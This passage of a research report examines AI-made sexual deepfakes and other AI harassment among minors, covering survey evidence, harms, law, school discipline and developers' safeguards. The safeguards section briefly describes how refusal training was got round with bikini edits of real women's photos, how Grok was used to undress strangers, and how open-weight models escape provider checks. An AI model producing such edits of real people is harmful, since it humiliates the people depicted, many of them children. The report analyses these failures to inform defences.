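Steel calls the study exploratory and warns that it covers only English speakers at a single point in time and shares the general weaknesses of internet surveys. But Steel also describes the sample as nationally representative, although Qualtrics filled quotas from a panel and did not draw people at random. Steel calls the victim figures a lower bound because the study left out images made by adults and teenagers may not know how far a picture has spread. Both omissions are real, but the figures are a lower bound only if respondents answered accurately.

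The study reports that some teenagers use these apps on their own pictures, which most other researchers have barely asked about. Its percentages are not a sound basis for estimating how many do. Repeating the study with yes/no answers and a random sample would settle much of the argument.

### The UNICEF estimate

The figure of 1.2 million children is a total, so comparing it with the percentages requires knowing how many children live in the 11 countries. Totals like this come from multiplying a survey percentage by a population, which also multiplies any error in the percentage.

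If 40 of the 1,000 children in a national survey said they had appeared in a sexual deepfake, the estimated rate would be 4%. For a random sample, the margin of error would be 1.96 × √(0.04 × 0.96 ÷ 1,000), or about 1.2 percentage points, so the true rate would probably lie between 2.8% and 5.2%. In a country with five million children of that age, the estimate would be 200,000 children, with a range of about 140,000 to 260,000.

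The range is usually wider because interviewers often visit several homes in each selected neighbourhood, and children who live near each other tend to have similar experiences. A thousand such interviews provide less information than a thousand from scattered homes. Statisticians adjust for this with a design effect. A design effect of 2 would increase the margin of error from 1.2 points to 1.7.

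The 1.2 million total depends heavily on the answers of a fairly small number of children in the largest countries. An error of one percentage point changes the total by 200,000 in a country with 20 million children, but by only 5,000 in a country with half a million.

The total also leaves out children who do not know that a picture of them exists. It is good evidence that sexual deepfakes of children are a problem well beyond the United States, but it includes pictures made by adults, so it does not show how often the maker is a classmate.

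### How far to trust the lower figures

The best-supported estimate is that 4% to 6% of American teenagers know of a sexual deepfake of themselves. Both Thorn surveys fall in that range, as does the figure of about 5% calculated from Common Sense Media's results. About 7% or 8% have seen one of another young person, and between 1% and 2% admit to making one of somebody else.

That last range is based on very few people. In Thorn's first survey, 24 of the 1,200 respondents said they had made sexual deepfakes, and some of them were as old as 20. Of those 24, 62% said they had depicted an adult and 36% said a minor, so only about nine people reported making a sexual deepfake of anyone under 18. Thorn treats its findings about makers as a rough indication.

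Several things lower these numbers. Making a sexual deepfake of a minor is a crime, and a teenager answering a survey on a parent's tablet may not want to admit to it. People often don't know about sexual deepfakes of themselves. In Thorn's second survey, 13% were unsure whether they had seen a sexual deepfake of another young person, almost twice as many as said they had. Thorn also points out that children who have had severe experiences or live in very strict homes may be less likely to take part.

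False answers can inflate the rate, and they matter more when the true rate is low. If one respondent in 50 answered a yes/no question at random, that alone would produce a rate of 1%, as high as the share of teenagers in Thorn's first survey who said they had made sexual deepfakes. Thorn used attention checks and screened for bots, but no check catches everyone. In the second survey, 11% of children aged 9 to 12 said they had used a dating app. Some surely had, but others may have been joking or not reading the question.

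The results for boys and girls are also puzzling. In the case reports, boys make the deepfakes, almost always of girls, and students in CDT's 2024 survey said girls appear in sexual deepfakes more often than boys. Yet in Thorn's second survey, 5% of boys and 2% of girls said someone had made a sexual deepfake of them. In the same survey, 3% of girls and 1% of boys said they had made one of someone else, whereas Common Sense Media found that 11% of boys and 4% of girls had made AI sexual content.

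Boys may appear in these pictures more often than the press suggests, for example when friends make them as a joke or a stranger uses them for blackmail. Girls may be less likely to find out that such pictures of them exist. But in a sample of 657 teenagers, one percentage point among the boys or the girls is three or four people, so a few false answers could reverse the pattern. Surveys this small are not enough to overturn the gender pattern in the case reports.

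These figures are good enough for a rough comparison, which shows that the press has reported only a very small part of what happens. Four percent of America's 15.3 million public high school students would be about 600,000. Even if nine out of ten of those answers were false or concerned pictures made by adults, that would leave 60,000 students, almost a hundred times the 640 children on Indicator's worldwide map of school incidents.

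### Whether the numbers are rising

None of the surveys shows an increase. Thorn's two surveys come closest to a series, because they used the same wording for their questions about appearing in a sexual deepfake and making one. Between autumn 2024 and autumn 2025, the share of teenagers who said someone had made a sexual deepfake of them went from 6% to 4%, while the share who said they had made one went from 1% to 2%.

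Neither change is large enough to mean much. The first is smaller than its margin of error, which is about 2.3 percentage points for samples of this size. The second is based on roughly 7 makers in one survey and 13 in the other. A real fall in the first figure would also be surprising in so short a time, because Thorn asked whether it had *ever* happened, and most of the teenagers who were 13 to 16 in 2024 were still in the age range a year later.

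Other results in Thorn's second report suggest that something about the sample or the answers had changed. The share of minors who said they had passed on someone else's nude picture without permission fell from 10% to 3% in a year. Reports of sexual messages and requests for nudes fell too. A different mix of children, or better screening that removed more false answers, seems at least as likely to explain these drops as better behaviour on all these measures at once.

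CDT's figure fell from 15% to 12%. If both surveys had 1,316 students, the margin of error on the difference would be about 2.6 points before accounting for weighting, so the drop could reflect a small real decline or almost no change. Because CDT asks what students have heard, the figure could also fall if students talked about such pictures less.

Common Sense Media and Steel have each asked these questions only once. The American fieldwork ended in December 2025, so its results predate the image tools released in the year since.

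Surveys of this size can show a flat result even when there has been a real increase. If the share of teenagers who appear in sexual deepfakes rose from 4% to 6%, researchers would need about 1,900 teenagers in each survey to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. Thorn asked 657 teenagers this question in its second survey.

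## Interviews and testimony: why minors make the images and how those depicted are harmed

In its first survey, Thorn asked the 24 young people who admitted making sexual deepfakes of others to explain why in their own words. A 14-year-old boy wanted revenge for bullying. A 15-year-old boy did it "just to see what it would look like". An 18-year-old man said he was aroused and not thinking straight, and an 18-year-old woman wrote, "Because I was dared to."

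Nobody knows which of these motives is the most common. Thorn published no counts, which was sensible because each person in a group of 24 accounts for about four percentage points. Ó Ciardha and colleagues list much the same motives for adolescents, but they cite Thorn's survey for them, so their list is not independent support.

The tools were easy to find. Of the 24 makers, 71% learned of them through social media, 53% through a search engine, and 25% received a direct link (they could choose more than one answer). Seventy percent downloaded an app from their device's app store. Easy access probably matters more for some motives than others. A boy acting on a dare may give up if an app blocks his request, while one who wants revenge has more reason to keep looking.

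About two thirds of the makers had shared the picture, including 30% who showed it to people at their school and 26% who sent it to the person depicted. Another 27% said they had shown it to nobody, so the person depicted may never find out.

Researchers have interviewed adults who make these images at greater length. For *Sexualized Deepfake Abuse* (2025), Flynn, Powell and colleagues spoke to ten Australians aged 22 to 53 who had made and shared them. The interviewees again mentioned curiosity, revenge and the approval of friends. One man who had shared both real nudes and fakes with his friends said they admired the real ones as proof of a conquest and the fakes as proof of skill.

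The adults' motives may not apply to teenagers. Adults who spoke of revenge had targeted former partners or people who had rejected them, whereas Thorn's 14-year-old was retaliating against a bully. Curiosity was especially common among those over 35, some of whom said the technology fascinated them because they had grown up without it, a reason that can't apply to a 15-year-old.

### Boys, girls and the joke

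There is very little evidence on whether boys and girls have different motives. Thorn did not break down makers' reasons by gender. Common Sense Media found that, among teenagers who had seen AI-made sexual content, 19% of boys and 10% of girls had looked for it or made it, which suggests that more boys have a sexual interest in it. Steel found similar use across demographic groups, but that survey's high figures are hard to trust. Published testimony about why girls make these images includes little beyond the young woman's dare.

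For *Sexualized Deepfakes in UK Schools*, Ringrose, Horeck and Rodda (2026) interviewed six teachers and four girls. Several teachers connected sexual deepfakes to growing misogyny among boys, which they blamed partly on social media. One girl thought the boys at her school repeated misogynistic lines because they found them funny, and did not really believe them. The researchers interviewed no boys, so these are other people's opinions of boys' motives. The girls had volunteered through a charity that works against sexual violence, and may notice misogyny more readily than their classmates.

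Boys are sometimes the target of the joke. One of the girls recalled someone editing a boy's face onto an image of a naked woman. Two of the Australian men had made sexual images of male friends to amuse their group, and one of them chose a friend whom the others were already teasing for "acting a bit gay". Some of the boys who report in surveys that they have appeared in a sexual deepfake may have been targets of pranks like these.

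### What other teenagers think

In Common Sense Media's survey, 82% of the 586 teenagers who had seen AI-made sexual content agreed that making such content depicting someone without their permission should be illegal. Girls were more likely than boys to agree strongly (72% compared with 57%).

In the same group, 23% agreed that such content is less harmful than real pornography because "no one gets hurt". The statement compares AI content in general, including pictures of fictional characters, with pornography that uses real performers. Someone could reasonably agree with it and still think that fake nudes of real people, such as classmates, are harmful and should be banned.

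Thorn asked more directly whether deepfake nudes of real people harm the person shown, and 84% said yes, 7% said it depends and 9% said no. But 20% of the teenagers in that survey thought it was legal for a minor to make one of another minor. Some of them may disapprove of the pictures without knowing that making one is a crime.

Disapproving of sexual deepfakes may also do little to stop people from making them. In Common Sense Media's focus groups about the survey results, a 17-year-old girl said the excuse she hears is that it's not really the person, so it's OK. Several of the Australian makers similarly accepted that sexual deepfakes could hurt people in general but made an exception for their own. One said that nobody in his group had thought about the woman's side, because they assumed she would never see the picture. Criminologists call such excuses "techniques of neutralization",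 which let people avoid guilt when they break a rule they accept. If teenagers use them too, lessons that only teach that deepfakes are wrong will repeat what most of them already believe. Lessons might work better if they addressed the excuses directly, for example by showing how often a picture shared as a private joke reaches the person in it.

### What those depicted describe

The most detailed accounts of harm also come from adults. *There is nothing fake about the harm* (Flynn, Eaton and colleagues, 2026) reports on the other half of the Australian project, interviews with 11 women and 4 men who had experienced sexual deepfakes or threats to make them. One woman became depressed and drank heavily. Another gave up social media and grew anxious about being in a room with other people. A third dreaded an employer's background check because she couldn't imagine explaining the picture to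 someone in an office.

Many of those depicted could not be sure the episode was over. A picture may survive on any phone that received it, and some people did not know whether anyone had shared it. "The unknown stuff kills you as much as the image that goes out," one woman said. Threats alone had a similar effect, because the person threatened was always waiting for the picture to appear. A student also sits every day among the people most likely to have a copy.

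Several of the women feared that nobody would believe them. Someone had opened an account in one woman's name on a subscription site and filled it with fake nudes. Her manager followed the account, and when she told him it was fake, he said he had thought it was her "side hustle". Another woman's former partner sent her the fake pictures of herself and insisted they were real.

Accounts from schools are shorter and often second-hand. An English principal told Ringrose and colleagues about a girl who withdrew from school after a sexual deepfake of her spread widely. The school eventually helped her regain enough confidence to return. The principal believed that feeling supported by their peers matters most to children aged 12 to 14 in that position. The researchers did not speak to the girl, who might have described her return differently.

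Some young people have spoken for themselves, including the girls at Cascade High School and those in the Lancaster case. Public statements and voluntary interviews leave out those who are too distressed or ashamed to talk and those who recovered quickly and saw no reason to speak.

Boys who are victims may find it harder to be taken seriously. A teacher told Ringrose and colleagues that the school treated a deepfake of a girl as abuse, but when boys photographed another boy's genitals and threatened to share the picture, staff only talked to them. The public seems to make similar distinctions. Flynn and colleagues cite research in Australia, Britain and the United States in which people judged male victims of sexual deepfakes to be less harmed than female victims, and Black women less harmed than white or Asian women.

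Sexual deepfakes also affect teenagers who have never appeared in one. Common Sense Media found that 67% were at least somewhat worried about it (71% of girls and 62% of boys). Of those who worried, 30% had made their accounts private, 14% had completely stopped posting pictures of themselves and 9% had deleted accounts. These precautions are mostly sensible, but they mean that teenagers who have done nothing wrong give up part of their social life.

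### How much of this has been measured

These accounts show what kinds of harm occur, but not how common or severe they are. To measure this, researchers could give the same depression questionnaire to students who appear in sexual deepfakes and to similar students who don't, then repeat it some months later. None of this research on sexual deepfakes did so. Flynn and colleagues interviewed each person once, had no comparison group, and called for studies that follow people over time.

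A comparison group is important because other mistreatment often accompanies sexual deepfakes. The woman who drank heavily had also just left a controlling partner. In its second survey, Thorn found that 59% of teenagers who had experiences with deepfakes or sexual extortion had also shared nudes of their own, or had seen or passed on someone else's. If one of these teenagers is depressed, it is hard to say how much the deepfake contributed.

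Opinion can also be mistaken for evidence of harm. In discussing what children depicted in such images suffer, Ó Ciardha and colleagues cite Thorn's 84% figure, which is the share of young people who *believe* the images do harm. Few of them had appeared in one themselves.

There is more research on real sexual images shared without consent. *Nonconsensual Dissemination of Sexual Images Among Adolescents* summarises earlier studies, mostly of adults, in which the people affected commonly reported anxiety, depression, post-traumatic stress and low self-esteem. Paradiso, Rollè and Trombetta (2023), in *Image-Based Sexual Abuse Associated Factors*, reviewed 17 studies of image-based abuse, found mostly small statistical links with psychological and social factors, and criticised the quality of the research. A later review, *Outcomes of image-based sexual abuse among young people*, still describes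 the consequences for young people as less well known than how common the abuse is.

A small statistical effect can still mean serious harm. Suppose 20 in every 100 teenagers have symptoms of depression, compared with 28 in every 100 of those whose pictures classmates have shared. Statisticians would call that a small effect because most people in both groups are well. But if sharing the pictures caused the difference, it gave symptoms of depression to eight more in every 100 of the teenagers depicted.

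### Whether a fake harms as a real picture does

Of the 102 young people who told Thorn that deepfake nudes do no harm, 28% said this was because the pictures are fake. This is a serious argument, since nobody touched or filmed the person and the picture reveals nothing true about their body or sex life. The person can also honestly say the picture is fake. A 16-year-old girl in Thorn's survey wrote that once everyone knows a picture is a deepfake, "all feelings of panic and fear are gone".

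A sexual deepfake shows something that never happened, and how much that matters depends on what the deepfake is compared with. A recording of a sexual assault documents a separate and terrible harm, which a deepfake made from a photo of a clothed classmate does not involve. But taking a selfie that is later leaked may have harmed no one. The harm starts when other people see the picture without permission, talk about it and keep copies, all of which can also happen with a deepfake.

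Saying that a picture is fake helps only if people believe it. A 15-year-old girl told Thorn that the person in the picture has "no way to prove" that it is fake. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes research in which most people who had been warned about deepfakes still could not tell them from unaltered videos. Even a girl who is believed has to raise the subject with classmates, teachers or the police, some of whom may not have known about the picture. Flynn and colleagues consider the burden of proving that an image is fake the clearest harm that sexual deepfakes add to those of real images. People may also keep looking at a picture and laughing at it after they accept that it is fake.

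One of the Australian women blamed herself for the fake, although she had never posed for it, and said she felt "part of it". Thorn found that 22% of minors blame people whose real nudes leak. It also warns against telling people depicted in fakes that they deserve support because they "never took a photo", since this implies that someone who did take one deserves less.

In a paper subtitled "What's the Harm?", Ó Ciardha and colleagues answer the claim that AI-made sexual images of children might be harmless when no real child is involved. Some philosophers made this argument about computer-generated imagery before today's image models existed. It does not apply to a sexual deepfake of a classmate, which shows a real child whom others at school recognise. Ó Ciardha and colleagues add that such a picture can spread far beyond the people it was made for, and the child may then go through the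 exposure again.

The paper is less conclusive about how severe the harm is. Its firmest prediction is that known kinds of trauma are "almost certain to persist" for survivors of sexual abuse when someone uses AI to alter or multiply the original images. The paper says it is too early to know whether AI-made images cause a distinct pattern of trauma. The clinical review *Technology‐Facilitated Sexual Abuse and Exploitation of Children Is Everyone's Problem* says only that a recognisable child "may" experience the same trauma.

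Some of the disagreement about harm is over what usually happens to the pictures. Thorn asked the 194 people who saw no harm, or thought it depended, what would make them more likely to see harm. Forty percent said viewers believing the picture was real, 33% said nobody being able to remove it permanently, and 29% said it having reached people who know the person depicted. At a school, the picture often reaches people who know that person within hours, and nobody can rule out that it will be impossible to remove permanently. On this evidence, a sexual deepfake can hurt someone in the same ways as a leaked nude. Nobody has compared people depicted in deepfakes with people whose nudes were leaked, so it is unknown whether deepfakes hurt as badly on average.

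### Who tells an adult, and who asks a chatbot

Thorn asked teenagers what they would do if someone made a deepfake nude of them, and asked victims what they had done.

| Response | Would do (673 teenagers) | Did (45 teenagers) |
|---|---|---|
| Tell a parent or trusted relative | 72% | 48% |
| Block the person online | 56% | 49% |
| Report the person to the app or platform | 55% | 39% |
| Tell the police | 51% | 30% |
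| Report the person to the school | 45% | 34% |
| Tell friends they know offline | 24% | 37% |
| Ignore it | 9% | 21% |

Teenagers who had been depicted in a deepfake were much less likely to go to adults than those imagining it expected to be, and more likely to go to friends. The right-hand column represents only 45 people, so each figure could be off by about 15 percentage points. The two groups may also have had different kinds of deepfake in mind. Someone imagining a deepfake probably thinks of the worst case, while some of the real ones may have been crude jokes that didn't seem worth reporting to the police.

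Thorn's headline figure is that 84% of everyone depicted "sought support", but it counts blocking someone as support. Among the teenagers, 76% sought help from someone offline. That is well above the 46% in an earlier Thorn survey who sought offline help after other online sexual experiences, though Thorn cautions that the two surveys are not directly comparable. One possible reason for the gap is that a deepfake among classmates is hard to keep secret, so parents and teachers may hear about it anyway.

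Shame and fear of blame keep many young people silent. Common Sense Media found that 34% of teenagers would like to talk to an adult about AI-made sexual content but don't know how to begin. Asked what would make them more likely to tell an adult, 59% said knowing that the adult would understand, and 53% said knowing that the adult wouldn't blame them. Others prefer to handle it alone. A 16-year-old boy in a focus group said that telling someone would "create more drama".

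Among teenagers who had seen AI-made sexual content, 42% would feel comfortable talking to a parent about something disturbing, but only 13% to a teacher or school counsellor, and 19% would talk to nobody. This is a problem for any safeguard that starts with a student telling a member of staff. Only 33% of those aged 15 to 17 would go to a parent, compared with 57% of 13- and 14-year-olds. Mitchell, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Image-Based Sexual Abuse*, describe disclosure rates as low for image-based abuse in general.

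Some children now ask a chatbot for help. In Thorn's second survey, 15% of minors who had had an online sexual interaction went to an AI tool for advice, compared with 7% who did so after bullying or other uncomfortable experiences online. Thorn's term "online sexual interaction" covers things like sexual messages and requests for nudes, so the 15% figure does not measure what children do when a classmate makes a deepfake of them. It also represents only about 40 children. In Common Sense Media's results, 10% of teenagers who had seen AI-made sexual content said they would be comfortable discussing it with a chatbot. Among 13- and 14-year-olds the share was 14%, close to the 16% who would go to a teacher or counsellor.

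A child who is ashamed may turn to a chatbot because it is available at midnight and won't tell anyone at school. But a chatbot cannot move the boy who made the picture to another class, or notice the next morning that the girl in it has stopped eating. Thorn wants AI companies to ensure chatbots answer children's questions accurately and direct them to places where they can report what happened and get help.

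## Harassment and impersonation without sexual images

A student can use AI to humiliate a classmate without making anything sexual. AI can clone a classmate's voice for a fake voice message or fabricate a video of a boy shouting a racist slur. It can also write posts for a fake account in a girl's name, create a screenshot of a fake chat with her, or produce a song about her weight. On some services, a user can give a chatbot her name and personality and let other people talk to it.

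These forms of harassment hurt in different ways. The racist video harms the boy mainly by deceiving people, so he can recover much of his reputation if everyone accepts that he never said those words. The girl's classmates know that AI made the song, and they laugh at her anyway. A chatbot can cause both kinds of harm, because students may pass it around as a joke and then share screenshots of its answers as if the girl it imitates had written them.

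### Few documented cases between minors

The best-known case of voice cloning at an American school involved two adults. A Maryland athletic director faked a recording of his principal making racist remarks, as Banerji (2024) describes in *Why Schools Need to Wake Up to the Threat of AI ‘Deepfakes’*. No comparably documented case between minors has turned up for cloned voices or for any of the other forms. *Artificial Voice Cloning in School Ecosystems* (Genelza, 2026) discusses the risks to students' health, but it is a letter to a journal's editor and contains no cases or data.

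The lack of documented cases is weak evidence that such bullying is rare. Indicator's map of school incidents covers only sexual deepfakes. Much of the detail about Sixth Ward and Cascade came from police and prosecutors, who have little reason to investigate a mocking song. According to Education Week (2026), no state, including Illinois, has a confirmed number of school deepfake cases.

Non-sexual material may also go unnoticed when it is part of a larger incident. Daniel Krause, an Illinois principal, told Education Week that deepfakes often occur alongside other kinds of cyberbullying. If a boy made a fake nude of a girl and also ran a fake account in her name, a news story would probably focus on the nude.

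### What surveys show about non-sexual deepfakes

CDT's surveys of American high school students suggest that more of them hear about non-sexual deepfakes than about sexual ones. In 2024, 40% knew of a deepfake of any kind and 15% knew of a sexual one, so at least 25% knew of a non-sexual one. The share was at most 36%, because 18% knew of one in each of the two non-sexual categories, offensive and harmless.

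A year later, CDT found that 36% of students had heard of a deepfake of any kind and 12% of a sexual one. By the same subtraction, at least 24% had heard of a non-sexual one, almost the same as before. The fall from 40% to 36% is about as large as the margin of error for samples of 1,316 and 1,030 students. Parents' awareness of deepfakes at their child's school rose from 17% to 27%, while teachers' awareness barely changed, so parents may be catching up with what teachers already knew.

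These figures don't measure how often one student targets another. The question also covered principals, coaches and students' parents, and CDT reported who shared the deepfakes and who appeared in them only when the deepfakes were sexual. CDT asked about fake video, photos and audio together, so there is no separate number for cloned voices.

Whether a deepfake was counted as having done no damage depends on the judgement of a student who had only heard about it, and the person in it might disagree. In PBS's *Rise of deepfake cyberbullying poses a growing problem for schools*, a researcher named Alexander sensibly suggests that parents ask children how they would feel if they were in a fake video, "even the funny one". But Alexander also guarantees that, "based on the numbers", any child will know someone who has made a fake video of some kind. CDT's numbers don't support this, since about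 60% of students had not heard of any deepfake connected with their school.

Others have also overstated the results. K-12 Dive, a trade publication, wrote that 36% of students "reported an issue in their school involving deepfakes", although CDT had asked only what they had heard. Banerji cites a September 2024 survey in which 67% of teachers, principals and district leaders believed a deepfake had misled their students. A fake clip of a politician could also mislead students, so the figure doesn't measure bullying.

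A Spanish survey comes closer, because it covers AI as part of bullying. In September 2026, the children's charity ANAR and the insurer Mutua Madrileña published their latest report, which found that 14.1% of pupils suffer bullying, according to RTVE's *El acoso escolar repunta hasta el 14,1% en España* (2026). El Diario de la Educación's *El acoso escolar se enquista* (2026) reports that one case in four lasts more than a year and that bullies increasingly use AI to manipulate pictures of their victims.

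The press coverage probably overstates AI's share. Qué!'s *Acoso escolar con IA* (2026) states in its headline that 23.5% of students use AI to attack classmates. That would mean many more pupils bully with AI than suffer bullying of any kind, which is possible only if they usually act in groups. The previous year's report gave AI's share of *cyberbullying cases*, and the 23.5% is more likely to measure the same thing. If a third of bullied pupils were bullied online, for example, 23.5% of those cases would amount to about 1% of all pupils.

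laSexta's *Ya lo sufre al 14% del alumnado* (2026) gives a third figure, that 80% of the students surveyed warn of AI being used to alter photos and make fake videos. With bullying at 14.1%, this cannot be the share who have been victims. It may reflect what students know AI can do. These figures also don't separate sexual pictures from other kinds.

### Why general cyberbullying rates do not show AI's part

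More than 58% of American teenagers have been cyberbullied at some point, and more than 30% in the past 30 days, according to 2025 research from the Cyberbullying Research Center. *Fast Facts*, published by ASIS International, an association of security professionals, says the rates have more than doubled in a decade and predicts that AI could make cyberbullying much worse. Most of that decade came before the first widely reported school deepfakes in 2023.

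Researchers usually classify cyberbullying by what happened to the victim rather than by the tool used. Florida Atlantic University's *Cyberbullying in Any Form Can Be Traumatizing for Kids* describes a study of 18 types, including exclusion from a group chat and impersonation through fake social media accounts. A fake account counts as impersonation whether a classmate or AI wrote the posts. The study found a strong link between cyberbullying and symptoms of post-traumatic stress, which is a reason to take non-sexual bullying seriously, although a link alone can't show that one caused the other.

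Suppose ten students at a school find fake accounts in their names in 2022, and another ten do in 2026. If the bullies wrote every post themselves in 2022 but used AI to write them all in 2026, a survey would still find the same rate in both years. A rise in the rate would be just as hard to interpret, because students might be spending more time online or have become more willing to report bullying.

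Adding one question about AI would help, but victims often can't know whether a person or a program wrote an insult. Researchers could offer "don't know" as an answer and also ask students who admit bullying others, since they know which tools they used.

### Safeguards that ask about consent

A nudity filter works by recognising naked bodies in pictures, but most of the material in this section contains nothing comparable. A video of a boy dancing badly is funny if he made it for his friends, but an identical video is cruel if it comes from boys who mock his walk. A company that blocked every unflattering video would also block satire and jokes between friends, and it would still miss a song whose cruelty lies in a nickname that only one class understands.

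A company can more usefully check whether the person being imitated has agreed. A voice-cloning service can ask the speaker to read a randomly chosen sentence aloud, then compare that recording with the uploaded sample. A boy who has copied a girl's voice from an old video can't easily produce the new sentence. A video service can require a live recording of the person's face and let that person decide who may use it. A checkbox confirming the person's consent offers almost no protection, because someone willing to impersonate a classmate will also be willing to tick it.

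Consent checks are harder to apply to children. A 13-year-old may agree because refusing would look unfriendly, or may agree to one joke and hate the next. The person depicted should therefore be able to see each new video before others do, and to withdraw permission later. Jiao and colleagues recommend switching off realistic editing of real people's photos for minors, which would avoid some of these problems. Someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer can bypass all of these safeguards. The safeguards also don't prevent invented chats, which contain no face or voice to match and which a student can fake without AI.

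A chatbot service can ban characters based on private individuals while allowing historical figures, but the rule is hard to enforce automatically. Thousands of people may share a girl's name, and a company has no list of private individuals to check against. Only Emma's classmates would recognize a real girl in a description such as "Emma, sarcastic, plays hockey." Companies could make characters created by minors private by default, which would at least stop strangers from finding them. They also need to let Emma report the character without opening an account, since she may never have used the service.

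Labels are most useful against deception. If a fake video shows a boy using a racist slur, a visible notice that AI made it could protect him, and a hidden mark in the file could help him prove his innocence to the school. But students can crop out a notice, and a screen recording may remove the information attached to a file, so a school can't treat a missing label as proof that a video is real. A label also does little for the girl in the mocking song, because nobody thought the song was real.

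School rules can cover conduct that a company can't detect, because staff can find out who made something and why. Krause suggests broad wording that covers "utilizing the likeness of someone" as well as inappropriate use of technology. Under such a rule, a school could act on a fake voice message without having to decide whether it was obscene. Illinois now directs schools to cover deepfakes in their cyberbullying policies, as Banerji reported in *Deepfakes Are Supercharging Cyberbullying. How Should Schools Respond?* (2026).

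### Impersonation, harassment and defamation

Minors are not generally exempt from these laws, although a juvenile court would usually handle a criminal case. American states define the offences differently. California makes it a crime to impersonate a real person online without consent if the impersonation is credible and is meant to harm, intimidate, threaten or defraud. A fake account that convinces a girl's friends could meet that test, but an obvious parody would not be credible. Harassment laws often require repeated conduct or an intent to cause distress, so a single unkind video may not violate them.

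In a civil suit for defamation, the person suing generally has to show that someone communicated a false statement of fact to others, was at least careless about whether it was true, and damaged their reputation. A realistic fake video of a classmate using a racist slur could qualify, because viewers would believe it happened. A song calling someone ugly probably would not, since it expresses an opinion. A label that clearly tells viewers the events are invented can also weaken a claim.

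A family can sue a minor for defamation, but few 14-year-olds have money to pay damages. Parents' liability varies by state and often has a cap. For most families, getting the video taken down and the bullying stopped will matter more than a lawsuit.

### When a public school can punish off-campus posts

Students often make and post this material at home. In the United States, the First Amendment limits what public schools can punish, because they are part of the government. It does not restrict private schools in the same way.

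The basic test comes from *Tinker v. Des Moines* (1969), a case about students who wore black armbands to protest against the Vietnam War. The Supreme Court held that schools may restrict speech that substantially disrupts their work or invades the rights of other students. In *Mahanoy Area School District v. B.L.* (2021), it held that schools have less power to act on what students say off campus. It ruled that a school was wrong to suspend a girl from the cheerleading team for a vulgar complaint about cheerleading that she had posted from a shop at the weekend. But it accepted that schools may still act against serious off-campus bullying or harassment of particular people.

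Two federal appeals courts applied that distinction in 2022. In *Chen v. Albany Unified School District*, the court upheld a California school's discipline of students over a private Instagram account with racist posts, some of them pictures of Black classmates. The account had only a few followers, but the court thought it foreseeable that the posts would reach the school. In *C1.G v. Siegfried*, another court let a Colorado student continue his lawsuit over being expelled for an antisemitic joke he posted on Snapchat. He was off campus when he posted it, and the joke did not target his school or any of its students.

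Neither case involved AI, but their reasoning should also apply to AI-generated posts because it depends on whom a post targets and what happens at school afterwards. A school would have good grounds to discipline a student whose fake racist video of a classmate led to threats in the corridor. Its grounds would be much weaker if a student had sent a mildly rude song about a classmate to two friends on a Saturday and nobody else had heard it. Even then, the school could offer the classmate support, speak to both sets of parents or change a seating plan, because the constitutional limit applies to punishing the speech, not to helping the student it was about.

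## Tests of general-purpose models: what their safeguards stop

A company that runs a general-purpose model on its own computers can check each request and each finished picture before the user receives anything. It can therefore stop a user from making a sexual deepfake, whereas schools, courts and social media platforms usually act afterwards. The safeguards are hard to evaluate, partly because a full test could mean making illegal images.

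### What OpenAI, Google and xAI forbid

The large developers have similar written rules. OpenAI's usage policies, revised in October 2025, forbid non-consensual intimate content and any sexualisation of people under 18. They also restrict the use of a real person's likeness without consent. Google's December 2024 policy on prohibited uses of generative AI bans child sexual abuse material, anything that facilitates non-consensual intimate imagery, and explicit content made for pornography. xAI, which develops the chatbot Grok, bans sexualising children and depicting real people "in a pornographic manner" in its January 2025 policy.

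xAI's ban was almost a year old when users of the social media platform X began undressing strangers with Grok. A written rule lets a company close an account afterwards, but it blocks nothing until engineers build it into the product. The wording matters too. A fake picture of a classmate in a bikini is arguably not pornographic, and a boy could still use it to humiliate her in front of the whole year group.

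### Safeguards built in during training

Developers can limit what a model is able to produce by removing sexual images, or images of children, from its training data. Ding and colleagues mention an undressing app from 2019 that could not generate images of men, because its developer had trained it only on images of women.

When developers filter billions of training pictures, some unwanted ones always get through. Researchers have found pornography, NCII and known CSAM in widely used general-purpose collections. Even perfect filtering of CSAM would not be enough, because a model can combine things it has learned separately, just as it can draw a purple giraffe without having seen one. Ding and colleagues cite research in which models could still generate CSAM after developers had filtered the training data. Developers can also leave out all nudity, or all children, but the model then becomes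 less useful for medical drawings or school textbook illustrations.

Later, in refusal training, developers give the model many examples of requests it should decline, until it declines similar ones as well. This works best when the request itself is plainly abusive, and less well when the harm depends on whose photo it is and whether that person agreed, which the model has no way to verify. According to Ding and colleagues, WIRED found that people had used ChatGPT and Gemini to alter photos of clothed women to show them in bikinis. Some companies are also adding "spicy" or "erotica" modes for adults. Their models can then no longer decline all sexual content, and have to distinguish fictional characters from real people.

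### Classifiers, with an example in numbers

A classifier is a program separate from the model, so it can catch requests that the model would have accepted. One classifier can check the request before the model starts, and another can check the picture before the user sees it. The second check is useful when a harmless-looking request leads to a sexual picture.

Suppose a company handles 10 million photo edits a day, and 1 in 10,000 is an attempt to make a sexual deepfake. Its classifier catches 99% of those attempts and wrongly blocks 0.1% of all other edits.

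| | Blocked | Allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 abusive edits | 990 | 10 |
| 9,999,000 innocent edits | about 10,000 | about 9,989,000 |

The 10 edits that get through each day add up to 3,650 a year. Only about 9% of the blocked edits are abusive, so if the company suspended everyone whose edit it blocked, it would punish about ten innocent people, such as a father who wanted to brighten a beach photo, for each guilty one.

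A slower second check on only the blocked edits would help. If it cleared 90% of the innocent ones and upheld 99% of the abusive ones, the number of wrongly blocked edits would fall from 10,000 to about 1,000 a day, while the number of sexual deepfakes that got through would rise from 10 to about 20. Whether that is a good trade depends on what a blocked user loses, which is usually very little. The company could also look for patterns across an account, since six blocked edits of the same girl's photo in ten minutes are strong evidence against a user, even though a single blocked edit is weak evidence.

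### Edits to photos of real people

A rule that protects only minors requires a judgement about age, and neither software nor people can reliably tell a 17-year-old from a 19-year-old in a photo. A company can avoid having to judge age, or whether the person is real, by refusing to undress anyone in a realistic photo. But this broader rule hinders legitimate services such as virtual fitting rooms.

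The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) bans AI systems intended to make NCII or CSAM. It also bans general-purpose systems if such material is a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider lacks adequate safeguards. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026 and carries fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*. Virtual fitting rooms and medical tools remain legal if intimate parts stay covered or the person shown has explicitly consented.

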